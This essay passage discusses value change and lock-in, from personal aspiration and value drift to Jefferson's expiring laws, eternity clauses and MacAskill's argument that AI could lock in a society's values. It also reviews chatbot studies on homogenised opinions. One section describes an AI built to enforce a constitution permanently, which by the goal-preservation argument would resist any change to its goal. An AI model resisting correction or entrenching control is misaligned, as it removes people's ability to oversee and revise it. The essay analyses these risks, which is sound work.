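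The obvious objection is that some value Tessa already has fully explains her case. Bostrom offers explanations of this kind for people who decide to have a child while expecting to come to value it for its own sake. They may already value being the sort of person who cares about someone else in that way. Or they may want certain experiences and a certain role in life, and accept the change in values that comes with them. Similarly, Tessa might already want to be cultured.

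We can test this by asking what else would satisfy her. If she only wants to be cultured, a class on painting should do as well, and learning enough to pass for a music lover at parties might too. If she would turn down both, wanting to be cultured doesn't explain her effort. A defender of the objection can reply that she has a more specific value, a wish to love this music. That may be true, but it describes her effort without explaining how she came to find the music worth loving.

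Either way, goal preservation gives Tessa no reason to resist. If Bostrom is right, she has a value about her own growth, which is one of the exceptions to his argument. If Callard is right, the argument assumes a complete set of values that people like Tessa don't have.

Aspiration is less helpful for deciding which new values to pursue. Rosen (2019), in *Matt Rosen ’20 reviews a recent book through a philosophical lens*, reports Callard's view that nobody can aspire to what isn't good. A man can work to become a gangster, but this is ambition rather than aspiration. Yet a young recruit may feel that he is only beginning to understand the gang's idea of honour, just as Tessa is only beginning to understand Brahms. He can't tell from this feeling whether he has an ambition or an aspiration. A partial grasp of a value can justify exploring it, but he should keep checking what he learns against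 what else he cares about, such as the people the gang robs.

### When leaving is a way of staying

Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time, and then do it. Many promise a tenth of their income to charity, which is a kind of Schelling fence. They also worry that they or their friends will stop caring, a change they usually call value drift.

LessWrong's *Value Drift* describes value drift as change in a person's or an AI system's values over time, often in ways nobody originally intended, and counts personal growth among the causes. By that definition, most people who became effective altruists did so through value drift. Others use the term only for a loss of altruistic motivation, which excludes the changes that lead people into the movement.

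Some members say that the movement itself has changed, with more emphasis on the distant future and more spending on long shots and on its own members. A woman who joined to fund well-tested health programmes might leave because she still wants to fund them. Defenders of the movement reply that its strategies have changed but its basic values have not, and that she is loyal to a strategy she has mistaken for a value.

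Behaviour alone doesn't show whether someone's values have changed. Suppose two donors both switch from funding malaria nets to funding research on preventing pandemics. One has always cared equally about everyone and has just learned that a terrible pandemic is more likely than he thought. The other has come to care about people who aren't born yet. Only the second donor's values have changed.

Drift here means a change in values that the person didn't choose and wouldn't have endorsed beforehand. Someone who moves to a rich city and slowly stops noticing inequality fits that description well, but a woman who reads, argues and decides that her parents need her more than strangers do may not, even if her old friends are disappointed. Anyone who calls a change drift is therefore already judging that the earlier values were better justified, or at least that the change came about in the wrong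 way.

The number of people who leave the effective altruism movement does not measure how many have changed their values. A person may leave because she has children, falls out with a colleague or moves to a town with no local group, and still give away a tenth of her income. In panel data, Kiley and Vaisey found more lasting change in what people joined and did than in their private opinions. If effective altruists are similar, more of them leave the movement than change their values.

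### Fixing only the rules of change

A person might avoid both rigidity and drift by keeping her meta-values fixed and letting her other values change. Meta-values are values about how one's other values should change. Judith could accept any change that comes from experience, argument or reflection, and reject any that comes from flattery, exhaustion or drugs. Something else could then replace her love of reading without any loss by her own standards, as long as the change happened in a way she approves of.

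Rules about how a person revises her values don't prevent a slide like Gandhi's, because every step might follow from honest reflection. She could also limit how far her values may move in total, but such a limit would have stopped the segregationist from giving up his views. A more flexible rule would require more scrutiny for larger changes. She might revise a minor preference after an afternoon's thought, but wait a year and consult people who disagree with her before giving up a value that has guided her whole life.

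But meta-values can change too. Suppose Judith trusts experience more than argument, and then hears a persuasive argument for trusting argument more. She should discount it under her current rule but accept it under the rule it supports. If she uses a third rule to choose between them, she can question that rule in the same way, and so on without end.

She could stop the regress by declaring one rule permanent, but then she could never correct that rule. The sect member who reflects only on approved books has the same problem. Requiring the top rule to approve of itself does not help, because his rule also passes that test if one of the books recommends reflecting only on approved books.

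The remaining option is to leave every rule open to revision, but not all at once, as with the planks of Blackburn's boat. Judith can make her meta-values harder to change than her other values, much as a country makes its constitution harder to amend than its ordinary laws. This slows the changes with the widest effects and gives her time to notice a bad one. But she could still replace all her original values one at a time, like the boat's planks. She also has to decide how much harder to make changing her meta-values, and she has only her current values to guide that decision.

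## How a society's values could become locked in

If Judith makes the rules for changing her values harder to change than the values themselves, and this goes badly, she is the one who suffers. When a country does the same, most of the people who will live under the rules had no part in choosing them. *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison (1789)*, written while the French were drafting a constitution, argues that one generation has no right to bind another.

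### Laws that die with their makers

Jefferson started from the principle that the earth belongs to the living "in usufruct", meaning they may live off it but not use it up. If a man could burden his land with debts that outlasted him, he could spend the income of several future generations, and the land would then belong to the dead. Jefferson thought the same was true of a nation. He imagined Louis XV's generation borrowing from Genoese bankers, spending the money on food and drink, and leaving later Frenchmen to pay the interest forever, which he saw no reason for them to do.

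Thomas Jefferson used a French table of deaths to work out how long one generation's authority lasts. He calculated that half the adults alive on a given day would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this up to 19 years and concluded that every law and constitution expires after that time.

Jefferson thought laws should expire even though the living can repeal them, because repeal requires a majority in an assembly that may be unrepresentative, corrupt or controlled by a faction. Bans on interracial marriage partly support his argument. Alabama's 1901 constitution contained such a ban. The Supreme Court made it unenforceable in 1967, but it stayed in the text until voters removed it in 2000, when about 40 percent voted to keep it. Under Jefferson's rule it would have lapsed in 1920. But Alabama's voters would almost certainly have renewed it then, so an expiry date helps only once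 enough people have changed their minds.

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (February 1790), Madison replied that the idea was a great one but would work badly. He argued that people respect a government partly because it is old, and a government that expired every 19 years would never earn that respect. Each renewal would stir up factions, and if they failed to agree, the country would have no government at all. Because most property rights also depend on ordinary laws, property would lose value as the expiry date approached, and people would have less reason to work on things they might not be able to keep.

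Madison also thought that the living owe something for what they inherit. Later generations benefit when a country borrows money to repel an invasion, so it is fair for them to pay part of the debt.

Madison also found a gap in Jefferson's principle. Jefferson would let the majority of the living decide, but most of the living never agreed to majority rule, because they were born under it. Madison concluded that people tacitly consent to established laws when they don't object to them, and that society would be impossible otherwise. This is a good defense only of rules that people are free to oppose. Enslaved people in Virginia, for example, were not free to oppose slavery, so any silence about it was not consent.

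### Clauses that nobody may amend

Some constitutions contain clauses that no majority may lawfully change. Germany's Basic Law begins its list of rights with the inviolability of human dignity, and Article 79(3) forbids any amendment that would affect this principle, democracy, or the division of the country into states (Constitute Project, *Germany 1949 (rev. 2014)*). The Basic Law's drafters had seen the Nazis use the previous constitution's procedures to destroy it.

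Under an eternity clause, which protects a constitutional principle from amendment, a minority can expect to keep its basic rights after a bad election. In *Eternity clauses in post-conflict and post-authoritarian constitution-making*, Suteu (2017) writes that these clauses appeal strongly to countries emerging from war or dictatorship. The main objections, set out in Roznai's *Necrocracy or Democracy?*, are that the clauses strengthen the "dead hand" of the past and stop the people from revising their own constitution. They may also make revolution more attractive, because anyone who wants to change a protected principle has no lawful way to try.

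A constitution can be nearly as rigid without a formal ban on amendments. According to *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?*, reformers have proposed thousands of amendments to the US Constitution in the last half-century, and all have failed. The only amendment to succeed since 1971 concerns congressional pay. Madison proposed it in 1789, and the states could still ratify it in 1992 because it had no deadline.

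But calling a clause unalterable doesn't make it last. The Fundamental Constitutions of Carolina (1669) gave free men absolute power over their slaves. The colony's founders declared the document unalterable for ever, then revised it within a year. Delaware's constitution of 1776 barred any amendment to its ban on importing slaves, but the state replaced the whole document in 1792. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton estimated that half of all national constitutions end within 19 years, which is also Jefferson's figure.

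### How long is a very long time?

If constitutions face the same risk of dying every year, then only about one in forty will reach its hundredth birthday. We can treat value systems in the same way. Let h be the chance that a value system falls in any given century. Its chance of lasting n centuries is:

S(n) = (1 − h)ⁿ

| Chance of falling each century | Lasts 10 centuries | Lasts 100 centuries | Lasts 1,000 centuries |
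|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 35 percent | 0.003 percent | Effectively never |
| 1 percent | 90 percent | 37 percent | 0.004 percent |
| 0.01 percent | 99.9 percent | 99 percent | 90 percent |

Value lock-in occurs when one value system becomes so entrenched that it persists for a very long time. In this model, that means h is very small. No sharp line separates lock-in from ordinary durability. A system with a 10 percent risk would look permanent to the people living under it, since it would probably outlast them and their great-grandchildren, but it would have almost no chance of lasting ten thousand years.

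The value of h depends on how closely we describe the system. Christianity has lasted for twenty centuries, but most Christians have changed their minds about slavery and about lending at interest. If a moral code has 50 independent parts, and each has a 1 percent chance of changing in a century, the chance that at least one will change in that century is about 40 percent.

Long survival is also weaker evidence than it seems that a value system had a low risk of ending (h). If a thousand value systems had each faced a 10 percent risk of ending every century, about 120 would still have lasted two thousand years by luck. Historians could easily find reasons why those 120 were so durable, even though all thousand had faced the same risk.

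### Could our values have turned out differently?

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill argued that societies are not all heading for the same values, which would make lock-in matter more. He thinks values are often open to change for a while and then become rigid, a pattern he calls "early plasticity, later rigidity". In ancient China, for example, many schools of thought competed for centuries. The Qin dynasty tried to impose one of them, Legalism, and fell after 15 years. The Han dynasty that followed came to favour Confucianism, which remained the official philosophy, with interruptions, for most of the next two thousand years.

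MacAskill's main example is the abolition of slavery, which he argues depended heavily on a campaign that began among a small number of Quakers. Without that campaign, he argues, slavery might have survived into the industrial age. The Dutch were rich and commercial like the British, but they had only a weak abolitionist movement and kept slavery in their Caribbean colonies until 1863. Huemer took every country's abolition of slavery as a sign that people were discovering a moral truth, but the abolitions were not independent of each other. Britain used its navy and diplomats to press other countries to follow its example, so the success of abolition in Britain may explain many of the later abolitions.

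We can't rerun history to find out. A defender of Huemer could say that some other group would have started the campaign a little later, and slave revolts like the one in Haiti would have gone on whatever the Quakers did. But the case shows that a difference of a few decades is likely, which would have mattered a great deal if somebody had been able to lock in the values of the time.

### A constitution that enforces itself

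MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that somebody may soon be able to lock in a society's values. People who wanted to control the future have always died, and they could not choose their successors' values or rely on the institutions they founded to keep doing what they intended. He thinks AI could remove all of these limits.

He takes the central mechanism from *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. The paper argues that institutions run by AGI could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years.

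Suppose one government dominates the world and wants to make its constitution permanent. It trains an AI to understand the constitution, with the goal of enforcing it, and makes every military and police robot obey that AI. It stores copies in many places in case of accidents, and from time to time it reloads the original to check that the versions in daily use have not changed as they learned. MacAskill compares reloading the original to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton whenever the Supreme Court is unsure what they meant. The AI would also have its own reason to resist any change to its goal, according to the argument for goal preservation.

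Copies are useful because the intact ones can outvote a corrupted one. If a stored copy has a 1 percent chance of being corrupted in a century, and three copies fail independently, the chance that at least two are corrupted is about 0.03 percent. With five copies, the chance that most are corrupted is about 0.001 percent. But copying protects only against errors that arise after the copies are made. If the AI's goal was slightly wrong when the government trained it, every copy will have the same mistake, and nobody yet knows how to give an AI a complicated goal nearly as reliably as this plan requires.

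The founders' intentions may also not settle every question. The man who believed in equality before the law in 1960 had not decided between two readings of it, and a perfect copy of his mind would not have decided either. An AI that enforced his constitution would have to choose one, and its choice might then last for ever, although nobody had meant it to.

MacAskill describes other ways people could gain control of the future. Death has always limited how long a ruler's values could dominate, but a ruler who could live indefinitely, or copy his mind, would escape that limit. In MacAskill's example, a digital Stalin fills the Politburo and the army with copies of himself. Parents or governments might also be able to choose the next generation's values, especially if most new minds are AIs. Cohort replacement, which accounts for much of the change in values in the surveys, would then no longer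 produce that change. A dictator whose subjects were all designed to agree with him would not need secret police. People might also learn to edit their own minds, which would let a zealot make himself unable to doubt his religion.

Other developments would reduce the shocks that have upset such plans in the past. Inventions would stop disrupting a society once it had discovered nearly everything it could. Rivals would no longer threaten it if one power dominated the world, or if defence became so much easier than attack that nobody could be conquered. MacAskill thinks defence could gain that advantage if people settle other star systems, because whoever arrived first might be able to hold them indefinitely.

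A government would not need all of this at the start. MacAskill calls the process by which short-term power grows into permanent power "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose a world government is 95 percent likely to keep power for 10 years, and uses that time to become 95 percent likely to keep it for 20 more, then 40, and so on. Ten such stages cover more than 10,000 years, and the government's chance of surviving them all is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. If it instead faced a steady 5 percent risk every ten years, it would have almost no chance of lasting that long. If the stages kept doubling in length and the government could also halve the risk at each one, its chance of never falling would be about 90 percent.

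Finnveden and colleagues say that a feature is locked in at a certain time if, from then on, far fewer outcomes remain likely in the long run. A society can keep changing after lock-in in this sense. For example, whether the United States or China comes to dominate the world might settle a great deal, even if the winner's government later changes many times. MacAskill expects events this century to reduce the variance in how good the future will be by about a third, and thinks most of the reduction will come from causes other than human extinction or AI taking power from people. He doesn't show how he derived this figure, and his argument that lock-in could happen is much stronger than his estimate of how likely it is.

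### Would competition keep values moving?

One reply is that no value system can stay unchanged for long while others compete with it. Robin Hanson's post *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* argues that even a power that ruled Earth for a very long time would face competition from expanding alien civilizations in roughly a billion years. This is a fair objection to the claim that values could be locked in forever, but a lock-in lasting a billion years would still justify most people's worries.

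Competition on Earth should act faster, but it is already weak according to Hanson's account of cultural drift. A single world government would remove what is left.

Competition can also favour the values that are hardest to change. Suppose a thousand value systems exist, of which 990 have a 10 percent chance of falling each century and 10 have a 0.1 percent chance. After fifty centuries, about 5 of the 990 will be left, along with 9 or 10 of the 10. Most of the survivors will then be the rigid systems, even though nobody planned it and they may be no better in any other way. MacAskill makes a similar point about cultures that are good at entrenching themselves. In this model, competition changes the mix of values for a time and then largely stops changing it.

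### Why good intentions may not be enough

MacAskill is fairly optimistic about where values will end up if nothing locks them in too early. He argues that people sometimes do good simply because it is good but rarely do harm simply because it is bad, so a wonderful future is much more likely than a terrible one.

Persson and Savulescu (2024) dispute this in *On the prospects of longtermism*. They accept what he says about motives but point out that it is much easier to harm than to help. Anyone with a car could kill a dozen people in a crowded street this afternoon, but hardly anyone could save a dozen lives that quickly. Bodies and ecosystems need many parts to work together, so breaking one can ruin the whole. Many losses can't be reversed, and the worst pain is more intense than the greatest pleasure. People can therefore produce a terrible future by accident, or as a side effect of wanting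 something for themselves and their families.

Factory farming fits their argument well. Hardly anyone wants chickens to suffer, but people want cheap meat, and the suffering has lasted for decades. MacAskill could answer that foresight and technology will reduce accidents and make such side effects cheap to avoid. That helps only if people care enough to pay the remaining cost.

Persson and Savulescu agree that values could become locked in, but they doubt that these will include longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority, because most people care far more about those close to them than about strangers who will live in a thousand years. They conclude that people will need moral enhancement, including by biological means, to overcome this partiality. But the power to edit people's moral feelings is itself one of MacAskill's routes to lock-in. If the designers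 of the enhancement were wrong about how partial people should be, the enhanced population might no longer be able to see the mistake.

### What chatbots do to people's views

Two recent studies of how people use language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, look for early signs of something like lock-in. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) starts with a mathematical model in which a group of people and a chatbot try to estimate a number. Each person makes her own measurements and tells the chatbot her estimate. The chatbot combines all the estimates and reports the result. She treats this result as independent advice, although it already includes her own estimate, so she counts that estimate twice. She then tells the chatbot her new estimate, which she holds more confidently, and the cycle repeats.

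Let n be the number of people, λ₁ the weight the chatbot gives to each person's opinion, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the chatbot's. The group is certain to settle on a wrong answer if:

nλ₁λ₂ > 1

The left-hand side is roughly the factor by which each round trip multiplies the confidence already in circulation. At 1.1, fifty round trips multiply it 117 times, while new measurements arrive at a steady rate, so early errors outweigh later evidence. At 0.9, the recirculated confidence fades and the group finds the truth. With 100 people, the weights only need to be above 0.1 to meet the condition. Qiu and colleagues note that people may trust a source less as the group behind it grows, which would make the condition harder to meet. The model concerns a fact with a right answer, so it applies to values only by analogy.

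They next ran a simulation in which a small language model played 100 people with views on topics such as whether population decline is good. The model also played an authority that could see and summarize everyone's views. After 200 rounds, nearly all the simulated people had gathered near one extreme. But the researchers had told the simulated people how far to trust the authority, and nobody received any new evidence. The model's own habits may also explain some of the agreement, since it played every part.

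The third part of the study used 837,989 real conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. The researchers measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics or religion in people's messages. Variety fell over the year among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. Among the heaviest users, all six measures of variety fell after updates, but only two of the falls were statistically significant.

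Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. What people type into a chatbot is also a poor guide to what they value. A woman who stops asking about religion and starts asking for tax help may be as devout as ever. And a year of messages can't show that any view has become hard to reverse.

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, measured people's moral judgements directly. They built two chatbots from GPT-4o, one that argued from deontology, which judges acts by moral rules such as never killing an innocent person, and one that argued from utilitarianism. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots, chosen at random, before judging it again, and after another two weeks they judged all the dilemmas alone again.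 The two theories conflict in half of the dilemmas and both reject the harmful act in the other half, so the researchers could score a person's attachment to each theory separately.

People moved towards the theory their chatbot had argued for. Just after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. The deontological gap had shrunk by about two-fifths and the utilitarian gap by a quarter, though Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight. If the deontological gap kept shrinking at the same rate, it would be about 0.1 after another six weeks. We can't tell from two measurements whether that would happen or whether part of the shift would last, as in active updating.

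The second experiment had 274 American participants, including a control group that used no chatbot. Afterwards, everyone rated 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had not discussed, on subjects such as abortion, vaccination and gun control. The increase in deontological inclination predicted lower support for 10 of the policies and less willingness to vote for any of the 11, perhaps because people who think in terms of rules are wary of approving anything that might be morally wrong. The utilitarian chatbot had no such indirect effect. These estimates depend on a statistical model of how the chatbots influenced people's policy views, and that model could be wrong even though participants were randomly assigned.

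Another reason for caution is that participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so they may have remembered their earlier answers. About a fifth of the people who began the first experiment dropped out. Neither experiment compared the chatbots with a human teacher or a book, which might have had as much effect. People who change their minds after one conversation can presumably change them back after another. The result suggests that people's moral judgements are easy to change, which is close to the opposite of lock-in. That could lead to lock-in only if nearly everyone consulted systems with the same outlook for years.

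### Keeping the question open

The best-known proposal for avoiding premature lock-in is the long reflection, which Toby Ord describes in *The Precipice* (2020). Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe and then spend as long as it needed, perhaps centuries, working out what kind of future is best before doing anything irreversible. MacAskill now treats this as one form of a more general aim he calls "viatopia", a state from which society could steer towards a very good future without yet knowing what that future is.

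Hanson attacked the idea in a 2021 post titled *'Long Reflection' Is Crazy Bad Idea*. He argued that millions of small choices add up to changes that nobody can reverse, so preventing irreversible change for centuries would take a world government far more intrusive than one that only prevented nuclear war. People would grow used to a static world and come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required broad agreement, a small group could keep it going forever. For example, if a hundred groups each had a veto and each independently had a 95 percent chance of agreeing to end it, the chance that all of them would agree is 0.6 percent.

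This is a strong objection to stopping all irreversible change, but a weaker one to banning a few specific acts, such as building an AI to enforce one constitution forever or claiming distant star systems for a single nation. Even a narrow ban would need an authority strong enough to enforce it, and that authority might be the first stage of MacAskill's escape velocity.

If the world keeps a diversity of societies, no central power has to do the thinking. Different countries could try different values, and people could compare the results and move. But some of those societies would treat their members badly while the rest of the world learned from it. Diversity also needs protection from any group that wants to end it. MacAskill calls this a "lock-in paradox", because we would have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more complete lock-in of values. Persson and Savulescu add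 that a tolerant society may fail to notice intolerant views spreading until the people who hold them are strong enough to win a fight.

A preference for reversible decisions is easier to apply. A country that preserves a forest or a language can later decide to stop, but if it lets either disappear, it can't undo the loss. But waiting is often irreversible too, for the people who have to wait. If a parliament had put off abolishing slavery for fifty years to keep its options open, abolition would have come too late for everyone who died enslaved in that time.

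Finally, Jefferson's expiry dates could apply to powers as well as laws, and MacAskill proposes explicitly temporary commitments. But an expiry date works only if somebody other than the person in power can enforce it. For centuries, Roman dictators took office in emergencies and gave it up within six months. Then Caesar, who commanded the army, became dictator for life.

### What might be worth fixing

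Expiry dates also put good laws at risk. Suppose a ban on slavery lapsed every 19 years unless voters renewed it, and each time they were 98 percent likely to do so. With about five renewals a century, the ban would have roughly a 10 percent chance of lapsing in each century, and would more likely than not lapse at least once within seven hundred years. A country that made the ban permanent would lose only the freedom to bring back slavery, which it has no good reason to want.

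But people who were wrong about slavery used the same methods. The US Constitution of 1787 barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress stop the import of slaves. In March 1861, Congress approved an amendment that would have permanently prevented it from interfering with slavery in the states. The Civil War made the amendment irrelevant before enough states had ratified it. Its supporters, too, thought they were removing a dangerous question from politics, so confidence in a value can't be enough to justify making it permanent.

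A better reason is that some rules protect people's ability to discover and correct mistakes. Enslaved people can't vote, publish or leave, so a society that enslaves them silences those who know most about what is wrong with it. The same reasoning supports making free speech, elections and the right to emigrate permanent. It doesn't support the 1861 amendment or Alabama's ban on interracial marriage, because neither made it easier to object. It also leaves most values, including nearly all those in Schwartz's circle, open to change.

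Even these rules need careful wording. The Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery in 1865, makes an exception for the punishment of crime, and Southern states soon used that exception to lease convicts, most of them Black, to mines and plantations. The exception is still in the Constitution, and removing it would take the same large majorities as removing the ban on slavery.
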